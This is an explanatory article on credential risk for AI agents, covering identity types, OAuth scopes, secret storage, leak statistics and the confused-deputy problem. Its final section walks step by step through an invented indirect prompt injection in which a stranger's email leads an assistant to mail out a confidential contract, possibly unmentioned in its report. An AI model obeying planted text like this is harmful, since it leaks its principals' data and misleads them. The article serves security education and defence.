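# AI agents as non-human identities: credential risk when agents act on what they read

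## What a non-human identity is and why an AI agent has one

A non-human identity is an account or credential that a computer system uses to recognise a piece of software rather than a person. A credential is whatever the software presents to prove its identity or permission, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Businesses have long used non-human identities to let a backup program reach a disk or a website reach its database, and AI agents now need them too. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools (functions it can call, such as "search mail" or "send refund") and chooses each action based on its instructions and what it has read.

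An agent that handles refunds for a small shop might read a support email from a customer whose kettle arrived broken, look the customer up in the shop's database to confirm the order, and call a payment company's service to send back £40. The mail provider, the database and the payment company each receive only a request over a network, which they must accept or refuse. The agent therefore needs a credential at every step, quite possibly a different kind each time.

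### The credentials in the example

The refund request must pass two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation determines what that requester may do. In the usual order, according to the security company Rapid7, the software presents a credential, the receiving system authenticates it, an access policy determines what the identity may do, and only then does the action go ahead. Authentication is more complicated when an agent works for a particular person. As South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, somebody then has to authenticate both the agent software and the user, and record what the user meant to delegate.

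In the shop's case the mailbox belongs to a support manager, so access comes through an OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard behind the screen where you allow an app to read your email. The manager approves, and the mail provider issues the agent a token without revealing the manager's password. This is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. The token also has a scope, the set of operations and data it permits. For example, "read and send mail" is a wider scope than "read mail".

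To reach the shop's own database, the agent might log in through a service account, which belongs to an application rather than an employee. Or it might present a workload certificate, a short-lived cryptographic document that the shop's infrastructure issues to one running program after checking that program's properties.

The agent probably connects to the payment company with an API key, a long secret string that the shop's software attaches to each request. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. Some keys have no separate account behind them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024), an industry body, notes that in such cases the identity can't be separated from the secret and the permissions come with it, which makes access harder to govern.

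Least privilege is the principle that an identity should have only the access its task needs. For the refund agent, that would mean reading one mailbox, looking up customer records without editing them, and issuing refunds but no other payments.

### How an agent arrives at a call

The agent goes round a loop of four steps:

1. **Instruction.** The shop tells the agent to deal with refund requests.
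2. **Reading.** The agent fetches the customer's message and the order record, and both become text in front of the model.
3. **Choice of tool.** The model selects "send refund" and fills in the order number and the amount.
4. **Call.** The request goes to the payment company with the shop's credential attached.

The reply comes back as more text, and the loop starts again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes much the same architecture. It stresses that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times during one task.

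Agents differ from older software in how they receive instructions. A conventional program acts on button clicks and form fields, which South treats as a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent may have to infer what the user wants, and how far its own authority extends, from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. Some of that text comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it (indirect prompt injection).

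### Four kinds of identity, two of them checkable

In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four meanings of "the agent's identity" and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. The last column below draws on their discussion of what each kind of evidence can prove.

| Kind | What it stands for | Typical evidence | Lifetime | Can a receiving system check it? |
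|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model: its weights, architecture and training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | No. A model card describes a model but proves nothing about which one is running |
| Agent | One configured deployment: its standing instructions, persona and tools | Agent card, hash of the instructions | A session or task | Not reliably. All of these can change |
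| Workload | One running process or container | Certificate or signed token | Short-lived | Yes |
| Delegated | Permission from a person or organisation | OAuth token | Set by the grant | Yes, for a single step of delegation |

In the shop, the model is the language model the developers rented. The agent is that model plus the shop's instructions and its three tools. The workload is one copy of the agent, perhaps among hundreds, now running on a particular server. The delegated identity is the manager's permission to read the mailbox.

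The database can verify a workload certificate, and the mail provider can verify an OAuth token. Model and agent identities are much weaker evidence. Two deployments of the same weights share one model identity even if they behave quite differently. A signature on an agent card (a file that describes an agent to other systems) can show that nobody altered the card, but the agent may still behave differently from the description, because an attacker can manipulate its instructions without changing the model. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the agent level.

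If the refund agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should have no more permissions than the first. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of such handovers.

Even with a perfect check, the receiving system can't predict what the agent will do next. The workload certificate, in their phrase, "authenticates the container and not the content". A delegated token is somewhat better because its scope limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't show whether a permitted action is appropriate. A token that permits refunds allows the agent to send £40 to the customer with the broken kettle or to somebody who never bought one.

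### Where the term came from

The US government had a similar term first, *non-person entity (NPE)*. NIST's glossary applies it to anything other than a person that operates in cyberspace under its own digital identity. The definition comes from a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general and is broad enough to include organisations and hardware. Reilly (2022), in *Preventing Unauthorized Usage of Non-Person Entities (NPEs)*, told readers outside the federal government that they might know these entities simply as service accounts.

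The term "non-human identity" gained ground in the security industry a little later. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, says that service accounts, API keys and OAuth apps are not new, but that the realisation that securing them has to be a priority is fairly recent. Skverer heads research at Astrix Security, which sells products for securing non-human identities and helped to lead the OWASP list, which did most to standardise the term.

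That list comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community known for its rankings of software security risks. Its Non-Human Identities Top 10 appeared in 2025. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article that Astrix contributed, explains that OWASP ranks risks by how easily an attacker can exploit them, how much harm they do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. First place goes to improper offboarding: accounts that stay active after the employee, service or supplier they belonged to has gone. The rest, in order, are:

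- leaked secrets
- vulnerable third-party identities
- insecure authentication
- excessive privileges
- insecure cloud deployment settings
- long-lived secrets
- poor isolation between test and live systems
- reuse of one identity across several applications
- people using accounts meant for software

The article's example of a long-lived secret is a Microsoft AI access token that sat in a public code repository. The token stayed valid for over two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data.

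Most of these entries describe administrative mistakes, such as forgetting an account, exposing a key or granting too much access. The list is well suited to credential theft, in which an outsider copies and uses a secret. None of the ten describes credential misuse, in which an agent uses its own valid credential for the wrong purpose. The list addresses misuse only indirectly, through entries such as excessive privileges that determine how much harm the misuse can do.

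OWASP came closer to addressing the second problem in December 2025 with a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) credits to more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Its third entry is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, illustrate this entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The two entries above it are goal hijack, where hidden prompts redirect an agent, and tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. The three overlap because a hijacked agent does its damage through tools and credentials it already has.

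PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of the identity entry, traces the problem to a mismatch between identity systems built around users and the way agents work. An agent without a distinct identity acts in an "attribution gap", where nobody can say for certain who did what. The summary's examples include a powerful agent that passes its full access to a narrow helper, and an agent that keeps credentials in memory where a later session can misuse them. The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it is less useful for building a fix. Otsuka and colleagues class it as "directional" because it defines no identity protocol and prescribes no authorisation controls that a developer could implement directly.

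### How many there are

Security companies publish widely different ratios of non-human to human identities. CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) put the ratio at 45 to 1. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, put it at 144 to 1 for the first half of 2025, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) put it at 109 to 1. The lower 2026 figure probably doesn't reflect a real decline.

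CyberArk's figure comes from a survey of 1,750 IT security decision makers, and Palo Alto Networks' from one of 2,930 security leaders. Cabra's employer, Entro Security, instead analysed more than 27 million identities in real company systems. That is firmer evidence in one way, but the systems belonged to Entro's own customers, and firms that buy a tool for managing non-human identities may well have more of them than most.

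The three also count different things. CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks count "machine identities", and Palo Alto Networks explicitly includes AI agents. IBM's *What is nonhuman identity?* reserves "machine identity" for devices such as servers and laptops, and calls its use for every non-human identity common but technically incorrect. Keys can also serve as identities, so different tools could count a service account with five keys as one identity or as several.

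The human count in the ratio is also uncertain. CyberArk's release states that the average staff member has more than 30 digital identities, but it doesn't specify whether the 45 is per person or per human account. In Entro's numbers, as Cabra reports them, non-human identities grew by 44% in a year while their ratio to humans grew by 56%. If both figures describe the same firms, the number of human users must have fallen by about 8%. Otherwise, the mix of customers changed or Entro calculated the two averages differently.

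Even with these caveats, software identities outnumber people many times over in large organisations. All three companies sell identity security and have an interest in a big number, but their figures would have to be enormously wrong for people to outnumber software identities. We can learn very little about AI agents from these ratios, because none gives agents' share of the total.

### The comparison with service accounts

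Many engineers think the vocabulary of non-human identity is marketing. In a Hacker News thread, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10*, one commenter who had known non-human identities only as service accounts asked whether the term referred to a special case. Davé (2025), who was marketing chief at a company in the business, lists as the first myth in *Top 5 Myths of Non-Human Identity Security* that a non-human identity is "Just A Service Account in Fancy Clothes". Even *Dealing With Non-Human Identities*, a post on the forum of the identity vendor Auth0, acknowledges that the old and new terms belong to "the same family".

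The sceptics are right about most of what the term covers. An API key in a billing script works as it did before anyone called it a non-human identity, and the advice about it (keep it secret, replace it regularly, delete it when the script is no longer used) is just as old. The broad label can also do harm. Cyber Daily's *What's behind the machine identity vs NHI tug of words*, an opinion piece from another vendor, argues that the label puts a temperature sensor, a service account and an autonomous agent in one category and so hides differences in how to secure them.

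The sceptics' case fails for AI agents because an agent chooses its actions from what it reads, while an ordinary service account runs fixed code. Suppose the shop replaced its agent with a script that takes an order number from a web form, checks the database and pays the refund if the order is under 30 days old. A reviewer could read the script, list every call it can make and give its account only those permissions. With the agent, the customer's message helps determine which tool the model picks next, so no reviewer can list the calls in advance. This is why Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

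Hostile input has always been able to subvert ordinary programs, but it does so through a bug, which a programmer who finds it can usually fix by keeping data and commands apart. An AI agent that reads a message and acts on its contents is working as its owner intended.

An AI agent and a script may hold identical accounts. A payment company, for example, receives the same API key whichever of them sent the request, and many firms do nothing to help it tell them apart. *Agents Are Not Service Accounts* (2026) reports that every French enterprise one practitioner observed over twelve months ran its agents on shared service accounts. In one variant, a sales agent, a procurement agent and a ticketing agent all used a single key. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent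 identities. The rest run them on shared API keys or on credentials inherited from people, so an agent's request can appear to come from a script or an employee.

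## How an agent gets its credentials and where they are kept

One agent often ends up with several kinds of credentials. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity company Orchid, describes an agent that sets up new employees. It connects to the HR system, the company's login service, the ticket queue, payroll and some internal apps. Each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or an account borrowed from a person. The agent's permissions accumulate over time, until it has far more authority than its original job needed.

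### Six arrangements

*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026) compares several ways companies fit agents into identity systems built for something else. The table covers those and the other common ones.

| Arrangement | What reaches the other system | How wide and how long | Name in the log | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's password or logged-in browser | The user's own login | Everything the user can do, until the session ends or the password changes | The user | Change the password and end open sessions, which also logs out the user |
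| User's local account on a computer | Whatever keys and tokens the user has saved there | Every file and saved login the account can open, for as long as each stays valid | The user | Stop the agent, then replace any secret it may have exposed |
| Static API key | A valid key, with no proof of who holds it | Often the whole service, until somebody deletes the key | The key or the account that owns it | Delete the key, which breaks anything else that uses it |
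| OAuth grant from the user | A token issued to one app for one user | The scopes the user approved, renewable until the grant ends | The user, plus the app if the service records it | Remove the app from the user's account |
| Shared service account | An application's login | The combined needs of everything that shares it, usually with no end date | The shared account | Disable the account, which stops everything that shares it |
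| Identity issued to the agent | The agent's own credential, plus the user's delegation if there is one | What its owner gave that agent, for one task or for its working life | The agent, and the user it acts for | Suspend that one agent |

A user who types a password into an agent gives it full access to the account, as Google warns account holders about any app that has their password. An agent that works in a browser where the user is already logged in never learns the password, but it can do much the same things. Kalyanasundaram objects that nobody can give such an agent less access than the person who launched it has, and that nobody can tell the two apart in the logs. Agents installed as browser plugins hold broad permissions but have no identity of their own, so the company's identity team can't list them or switch them off.

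Changing the password is a blunt way to withdraw access, and it can leave some access in place. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels the tokens of most apps that read the user's mail. It doesn't cancel app passwords, which are separate passwords that some older programs use, or the access of programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool.

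Coding agents usually run on a laptop under the developer's account. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials they typically inherit: an SSH key for logging in to servers, a GitHub access token, a saved login for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages. The agent can use these because they were already on the machine and it runs its commands as the developer, who probably never decided to give it any of them.

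OpenAI also documents how users can copy their personal login file for Codex, its coding agent, to an automation server so that jobs there run as that user. It describes this as an advanced method for trusted private systems and recommends an API key for most automation. Google tells developers on its cloud platform not to use personal credentials for server-to-server work, because the session may expire when nobody is there to log in again.

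An API key gives the job a credential separate from the person's, but Fisher and Galluzzo point out in NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) that a static key, like a bearer token, doesn't prove identity. Such keys also tend to give access to a whole service rather than just the part an agent needs.

A service account has the same weakness when several agents share it, and Kalyanasundaram adds that it typically has no designated owner or expiry date. He calls an ownerless account with too many permissions, attached to software that makes its own decisions, "close to a worst case". Having the agent use a person's account doesn't solve the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, gives the hypothetical example of an operations agent that uses an engineer's credentials to change live systems. Afterwards, no one can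 tell from the logs whether the engineer or the agent made the changes.

Giving an agent its own identity solves both the log problem and the withdrawal problem. The Coalition wants each agent to have its own baseline permissions, separate from any it borrows from a user, and wants the token to name both the agent and the user when the agent acts on the user's behalf. An administrator can then suspend the refund agent without locking the support manager out of her mailbox.

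Experts disagree about how much new technology this requires. Kalyanasundaram, whose employer WSO2 sells identity software, argues that extensions to existing standards such as OAuth are enough. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending human identity systems will not work and that designers must start from first principles. The two sides differ little on the ordinary case of one agent working for one user, since Otsuka and colleagues accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. A shop with one refund agent therefore doesn't need to wait for the disagreement to be resolved. Otsuka and colleagues have a much stronger case when it comes to long chains of agents.

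### What a mailbox permission allows

Suppose the support manager connects an email assistant to her Gmail account. The assistant's developer chooses which scopes to request, and she approves or refuses them on Google's consent screen. Google's current documentation defines the main scopes as follows.

| Scope | Read messages | Send messages | Delete permanently | Google's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
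| Read-only (`gmail.readonly`) | Yes, and settings | No | No | Restricted |
| Send (`gmail.send`) | No | Yes | No | Sensitive |
| Modify (`gmail.modify`) | Yes | Yes | No | Restricted |
| Full mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, bypassing the trash | Restricted |

With the read-only scope, the assistant can summarise the morning's complaints but can't answer them. It can also read everything else in the mailbox, including old contracts and new password-reset links. None of the scopes in Google's documentation limits an app to certain senders, folders or dates. The closest are narrow scopes for add-ons, which work only while the user is running the add-on, and a metadata scope, which shows headers and labels but not the message body.

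With the send scope, the assistant can write to anyone in the manager's name but can't read the replies. An assistant that answers customers therefore needs both the read and send scopes, or the modify scope, which combines them.

Very few assistants need the full-mailbox scope. Google advises developers to request it only if the app must delete mail immediately and permanently, because narrower scopes cover every other action. However, Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the full-mailbox scope for any use of the older mail protocols IMAP, SMTP and POP3, so an assistant built on IMAP gets permission to delete mail permanently even if it only reads mail.

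Google's scope classes suggest that it considers reading mail riskier than sending it. An app that stores restricted data on its servers or transmits it must pass a security assessment, while the send scope requires a lighter review. This ordering makes sense for privacy but fits agents less well, because an agent whose Gmail access is read-only may have another tool that sends data out, and Google's review of one scope can't account for that.

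The grant lasts much longer than any single access token. When the manager approves, the assistant can receive an access token, which is usually valid for about an hour, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking her again. Unified.to, a company that sells software for connecting apps, reports that Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use. An assistant that checks the mail every morning will never reach that limit, so in practice the grant lasts until she revokes it.

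According to Google, she can revoke the app's access at any time by removing it from her account's connections page. This doesn't affect data the assistant has already read. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns that a linked app may keep data users have shared with it, and directs them to the app's website to delete that data.

### Where the secret sits

Every arrangement stores some secret somewhere, and the location determines who else can use it. The simplest location is a **configuration file**, a text file that a program reads when it starts. Any other program running under the same user account can usually read the file too. If a developer uploads the file along with the code, everyone with access to the code can also read it.

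According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex can save its login either in the operating system's credential store or in a plain file, which OpenAI tells users to treat like a password. In automatic mode, Codex uses the file only if the credential store isn't available.

An **environment variable** is a value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Storing a secret in one keeps it out of the code, but the agent can read it, and so can any program the agent launches unless somebody removes it first. An agent that installs a software package may therefore expose its credentials to whoever wrote the installation script.

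A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can touch, but it doesn't necessarily keep them from reading credentials. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, sandboxed commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, could read the whole computer by default, except for certain blocked directories. In 2026, the developer blog Arrange Act Assert reported that sandboxed commands could still read credential files by default. It recommends a newer setting that blocks access to files the user names and removes sensitive environment variables before each command runs.

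Secrets end up in **logs** by accident. Google discourages developers from putting tokens in web addresses because servers often write those addresses to log files. Support staff and monitoring tools can then read the tokens.

The **model's context**, meaning the text in front of the model, is the only place on this list that older software didn't have. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how secrets get there. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, filtered them for code and text that handled credentials, and ran 3,156 candidates in isolated containers with fake keys. They ran each one with an ordinary request and again with hostile instructions hidden in content the skill would process.

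Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The leaks were careless in 437 of these skills and malicious in 83. Among the careless cases, 73.5% of the individual flaws came from debugging output. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints a token to the screen during testing and forgets to remove it. This is worse in an agent than in a conventional program because the framework feeds whatever a script prints to the model, so the token becomes part of the conversation. One Google Workspace skill printed both the access token and the refresh token this way.

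If a token is in the model's context, the model can repeat it to anyone who can question the agent, or write it into a file or message. This may have happened on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post. In a scan of public posts and comments there, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key. The scan checked only the pattern, so some of these may be keys that no longer work or invented examples.

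A **vault** is a separate program that holds secrets and releases them, or uses them on the agent's behalf, when a request meets its rules. For high-security deployments, Anthropic recommends a version of this that keeps credentials outside the boundary containing the agent. The key then never enters the model's context, so the model can't repeat it. Ganesan notes that the secrets in a vault are usually still bearer tokens, so a copy taken anywhere outside the vault works as well as the original.

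### Theft and misuse

Where the secret is kept matters much more for credential theft than for credential misuse. A thief has to copy the secret first, whereas misuse happens through an agent that can already use the credential, so the secret stays where it was.

In the refund shop, a thief might find the payment key in a configuration file and send himself refunds from his own laptop. A dishonest customer without the key could get the same money by writing an email that leads the agent to refund an order that never existed, and the payment company would again receive a valid key.

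Ganesan makes the same distinction in his list of attackers. One attacker controls text that the agent reads and can use it to steer the agent's actions. Another runs malicious code on the agent's computer and tries to copy the keys. Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in secure hardware, which should prevent copying, but he concedes that an attacker who controls the text could still misuse any service the agent has permission to use.

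Theft and misuse leave different traces and need different fixes. A thief's requests may come from an unfamiliar address or at an odd hour, while an agent misusing its own credential sends requests from its usual server. Replacing the shop's payment key locks out a thief, but the agent receives the new key and can misuse that too. Tokens that expire quickly or work only for their rightful holder mainly help against theft. A narrow scope helps against both problems, because it limits what anyone can do with the credential.

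An attacker who can misuse an agent's credentials can also steal them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 237 of the 520 leaking skills generally behaved well in ordinary use and exposed credentials only when the content they processed contained hostile instructions. The agent had legitimate access to the key, but the planted text led it to give the key away, and the attacker could then use the key without the agent.

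### How common each arrangement is

Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which would leave about a third using credentials inherited from people. Both percentages come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing APIs.

That arithmetic is unreliable because the two percentages may answer separate questions, and the 45.6% may cover only how agents authenticate to one another. It is safer to read the survey as evidence that shared keys are very common and separate agent identities are unusual. In the same survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

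A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance with the identity company Strata, had similar results. It found that 44% of respondents use or plan to use static API keys for agents, and 43% use or plan to use usernames and passwords. Shared service accounts were the other leading method. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% keep a real-time register of their agents, so many respondents were probably estimating. Vendors that sell remedies for these problems were involved in both surveys. However, admitting to bad practices makes respondents look bad, so gross exaggeration is less likely.

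Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The analysis found that 88% of the servers need credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth. Many of these servers may have few users, so the percentages describe what developers build more than what large companies run.

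GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 28.65 million new ones in code that developers uploaded publicly to GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of leaked secrets for AI services rose 81%, to about 1.28 million.

The total rose because public uploads to GitHub grew by 43% in the same year. The number of leaked secrets per upload fell by about 6%, so the higher total is weak evidence that people became more careless. AI assistance may still make leaks more common. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of uploads made with Claude Code, about twice the overall rate of 1.5%. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since a person decides what to accept and upload, and people who use coding agents may be working on projects that need more keys.

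For agents, the most relevant figure is from MCP configuration files on public GitHub, where GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. The true number of working secrets is likely higher, because many kinds of key can't be checked automatically. Private code is probably worse, since GitGuardian estimates that an internal repository is roughly six times as likely as a public one to contain a secret. About 28% of the incidents it records begin entirely outside code, in places such as Slack and Jira.

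Shai-Hulud 2.0, a malicious program that spread through software packages in late 2025, published the secrets it stole, which gave a rare view of what individual machines store. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build servers and the rest largely personal workstations. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. Each secret had about nine copies on average, so deleting a key from one file would rarely have been enough to remove it.

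### Why the shortcuts persist

Fisher and Galluzzo draw on public comments on NIST's earlier concept paper and on conversations with companies that build and use agents. They describe people who share passwords with agents, static keys that never expire, broad permissions, and agents that run under a user's local account. MCP allows an agent to ask its user for more information partway through a task, and they caution that some agents may use this to request a password. The protocol's documentation warns against doing so.

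Fisher and Galluzzo stress that these faults are not new and that security staff have spent decades trying to remove them. They think the faults have returned because companies want to show quickly that their spending on AI pays off, and a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version working. In a comment under their article, a reader from the security company Atsign described each habit as "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

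GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for MCP often recommend putting API keys directly into configuration files or command lines. A safer method such as OAuth takes more work to set up. To read a customer's Gmail through OAuth, a developer has to register the app, build the consent step and, for a restricted scope, go through Google's verification. The developer can avoid these steps if the customer pastes a password into the agent instead.

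A shortcut can be reasonable in an experiment. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts narrow, frequently replaced API keys for simple agents that do low-risk work, though it wants companies to move away from them over time. But experiments turn into products and keep the same credentials. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Secrets are also harder to remove once the code containing them has been copied. After Chen and colleagues reported the hardcoded secrets they found, most developers removed them, but the same secrets survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

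Companies can refuse to connect an agent that lacks a proper identity. They have much less control over a customer who gives a shopping agent the password to an online account, because the agent's requests may look exactly like the customer's own. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way.

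## How text the agent reads becomes an authorised action

Suppose the support manager at the refund shop has given her email assistant the modify scope, which lets it read her mail and send mail from her account. She asks it to summarise the complaints that arrived overnight. One is from a man who has never bought anything from the shop. Most of his message is a plausible complaint about a late delivery, but he included one sentence meant for the assistant, asking it to send a copy of the shop's contract with its kettle supplier to an outside address.

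This invented case then runs as follows:

1. **Delivery.** The mail provider accepts the stranger's message, since anyone may write to a support address. The message has no malware and no forged sender, so a spam filter has little reason to stop it.
2. **Reading.** The assistant calls its "search mail" tool. The software around the model attaches the manager's OAuth token to the request, and the provider returns eleven unread messages, including the stranger's.
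3. **The mistake.** The text of all eleven messages now sits in front of the model, below the manager's request. The model treats the stranger's sentence as part of the job.
4. **Fetching the contract.** The assistant searches the mailbox again with the same token and finds the contract in a thread from last year.
5. **Sending.** The model selects "send mail" and fills in the outside address and the text of the contract. The software attaches the token, and the provider sends the message.
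6. **Reporting back.** The assistant gives the manager an accurate summary of the complaints, which may or may not mention the extra email.

In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. US government testers also call this agent hijacking.

The provider runs several checks before it sends the message in step 5.

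| What the provider checks | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the provider issue this token? | Yes |
| Is the token still valid? | Yes |
| Does it belong to an app the manager approved? | Yes |
| Does it cover this mailbox? | Yes |
| Does its scope include sending? | Yes |

All five answers are correct. The provider can't check whether the manager wanted to send this email, because the request contains no record of what prompted it. The request would look much the same if she had asked the assistant to send the contract to her accountant.

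The assistant misused a token it rightfully held, so the outcome would have been the same if the token had expired sooner or worked only for the assistant. The log doesn't help much either, because it shows the assistant acting for the manager, which happens every morning.

The stranger needed only the address of a mailbox the assistant reads. He never logged in to anything, and if he had asked the provider for the contract himself, it would have refused because he has no token for that mailbox.

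### Why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of the indirect form, in which an attacker leaves text where an application will find it and feed it to its language model. Because applications give models outside material and let them call other programs, the attacker can reach a user from a distance. Greshake and colleagues classified these threats and demonstrated several, both on applications they had built for the purpose and on real systems such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time.

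The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the emails as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to access tokens). Before each step, the software builds this sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the eleven emails and any earlier tool results. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A tool call is also predicted text, which the surrounding software recognises by its format and carries out.

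Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's request begins and where a tool result begins, and AI companies train their models to give the user's words more weight than a tool result. But the model processes the markers as tokens like any others, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the model blocks a sentence in an email from affecting which tool it picks. Often the assistant couldn't do its job unless the emails affected that choice.

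Many security engineers compare this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types in the surname box into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

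*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Its author, David C, a technical director at the centre, finds that people with experience in web security often assume the attacks are alike, and he worries that they will rely on the wrong defences as a result. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation between them. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers are trying to detect attacks, train models to prioritise real instructions, and mark data as data, but he objects that all these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

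The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, takes a slightly different view. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, calls hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem". The two views are compatible because SQL injection and prompt injection both arise when a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data, but only SQL injection has a known fix that removes this cause.

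David C's argument shows that current models can't be guaranteed to separate instructions from data, but not how often they will fail. People have no separate channel for instructions either, and most office workers wouldn't send a contract to a stranger because a complaint contained an instruction to do so. A model could in principle learn judgement as good as theirs, or better, though people often fall for phishing emails.

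Even a model that recognised every instruction would struggle, in some jobs, to decide which ones to follow. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the recruitment system that scores it to approve him. A CV has no reason to contain instructions to the software, so the system could ignore any it finds. The refund agent can't ignore instructions from strangers, because the shop runs it to act on requests like "Please refund my order". An honest customer and a fraudster may write exactly the same words and differ only in whether the shop owes them money.

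### The confused deputy

Computer scientists named this kind of failure long before language models could call tools. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can manipulate into using it for them. Norm Hardy introduced the idea in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

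Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its staff had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX and gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

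Hardy has trouble finding anything to blame. The programmers could have stopped the compiler from writing debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people might have had a legitimate reason to put it there. They could have blocked the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and they would have had to update the list of blocked files each time somebody added one. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its licence.

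According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare authorised it to write the statistics, and the customer authorised it to write the debugging output. The compiler couldn't indicate which authority it was using, so when it wrote to the file the customer had named, the operating system allowed the write under Tymshare's authority.

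Later writers call this *ambient authority*. A program with ambient authority doesn't specify which permission a request relies on, and the system allows the request if any permission the program holds covers it. The email assistant's token works the same way because the software attaches it to every call, whether the call came from the manager's request or the stranger's sentence.

Tymshare first let programs "switch hats", that is, state whose authority they were using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access.

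Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a particular thing and give their holder permission to use it. Under this design, the customer would hand the compiler a capability for his output file instead of typing a name. He would have no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't direct the compiler to it.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

Like the compiler, the assistant has authority that the person behind the request lacks. The stranger couldn't read the manager's mailbox, and Tymshare's customer couldn't write to the billing file, but each got a program to do it. In both cases, the system guarding the resource checked only the program's permissions.

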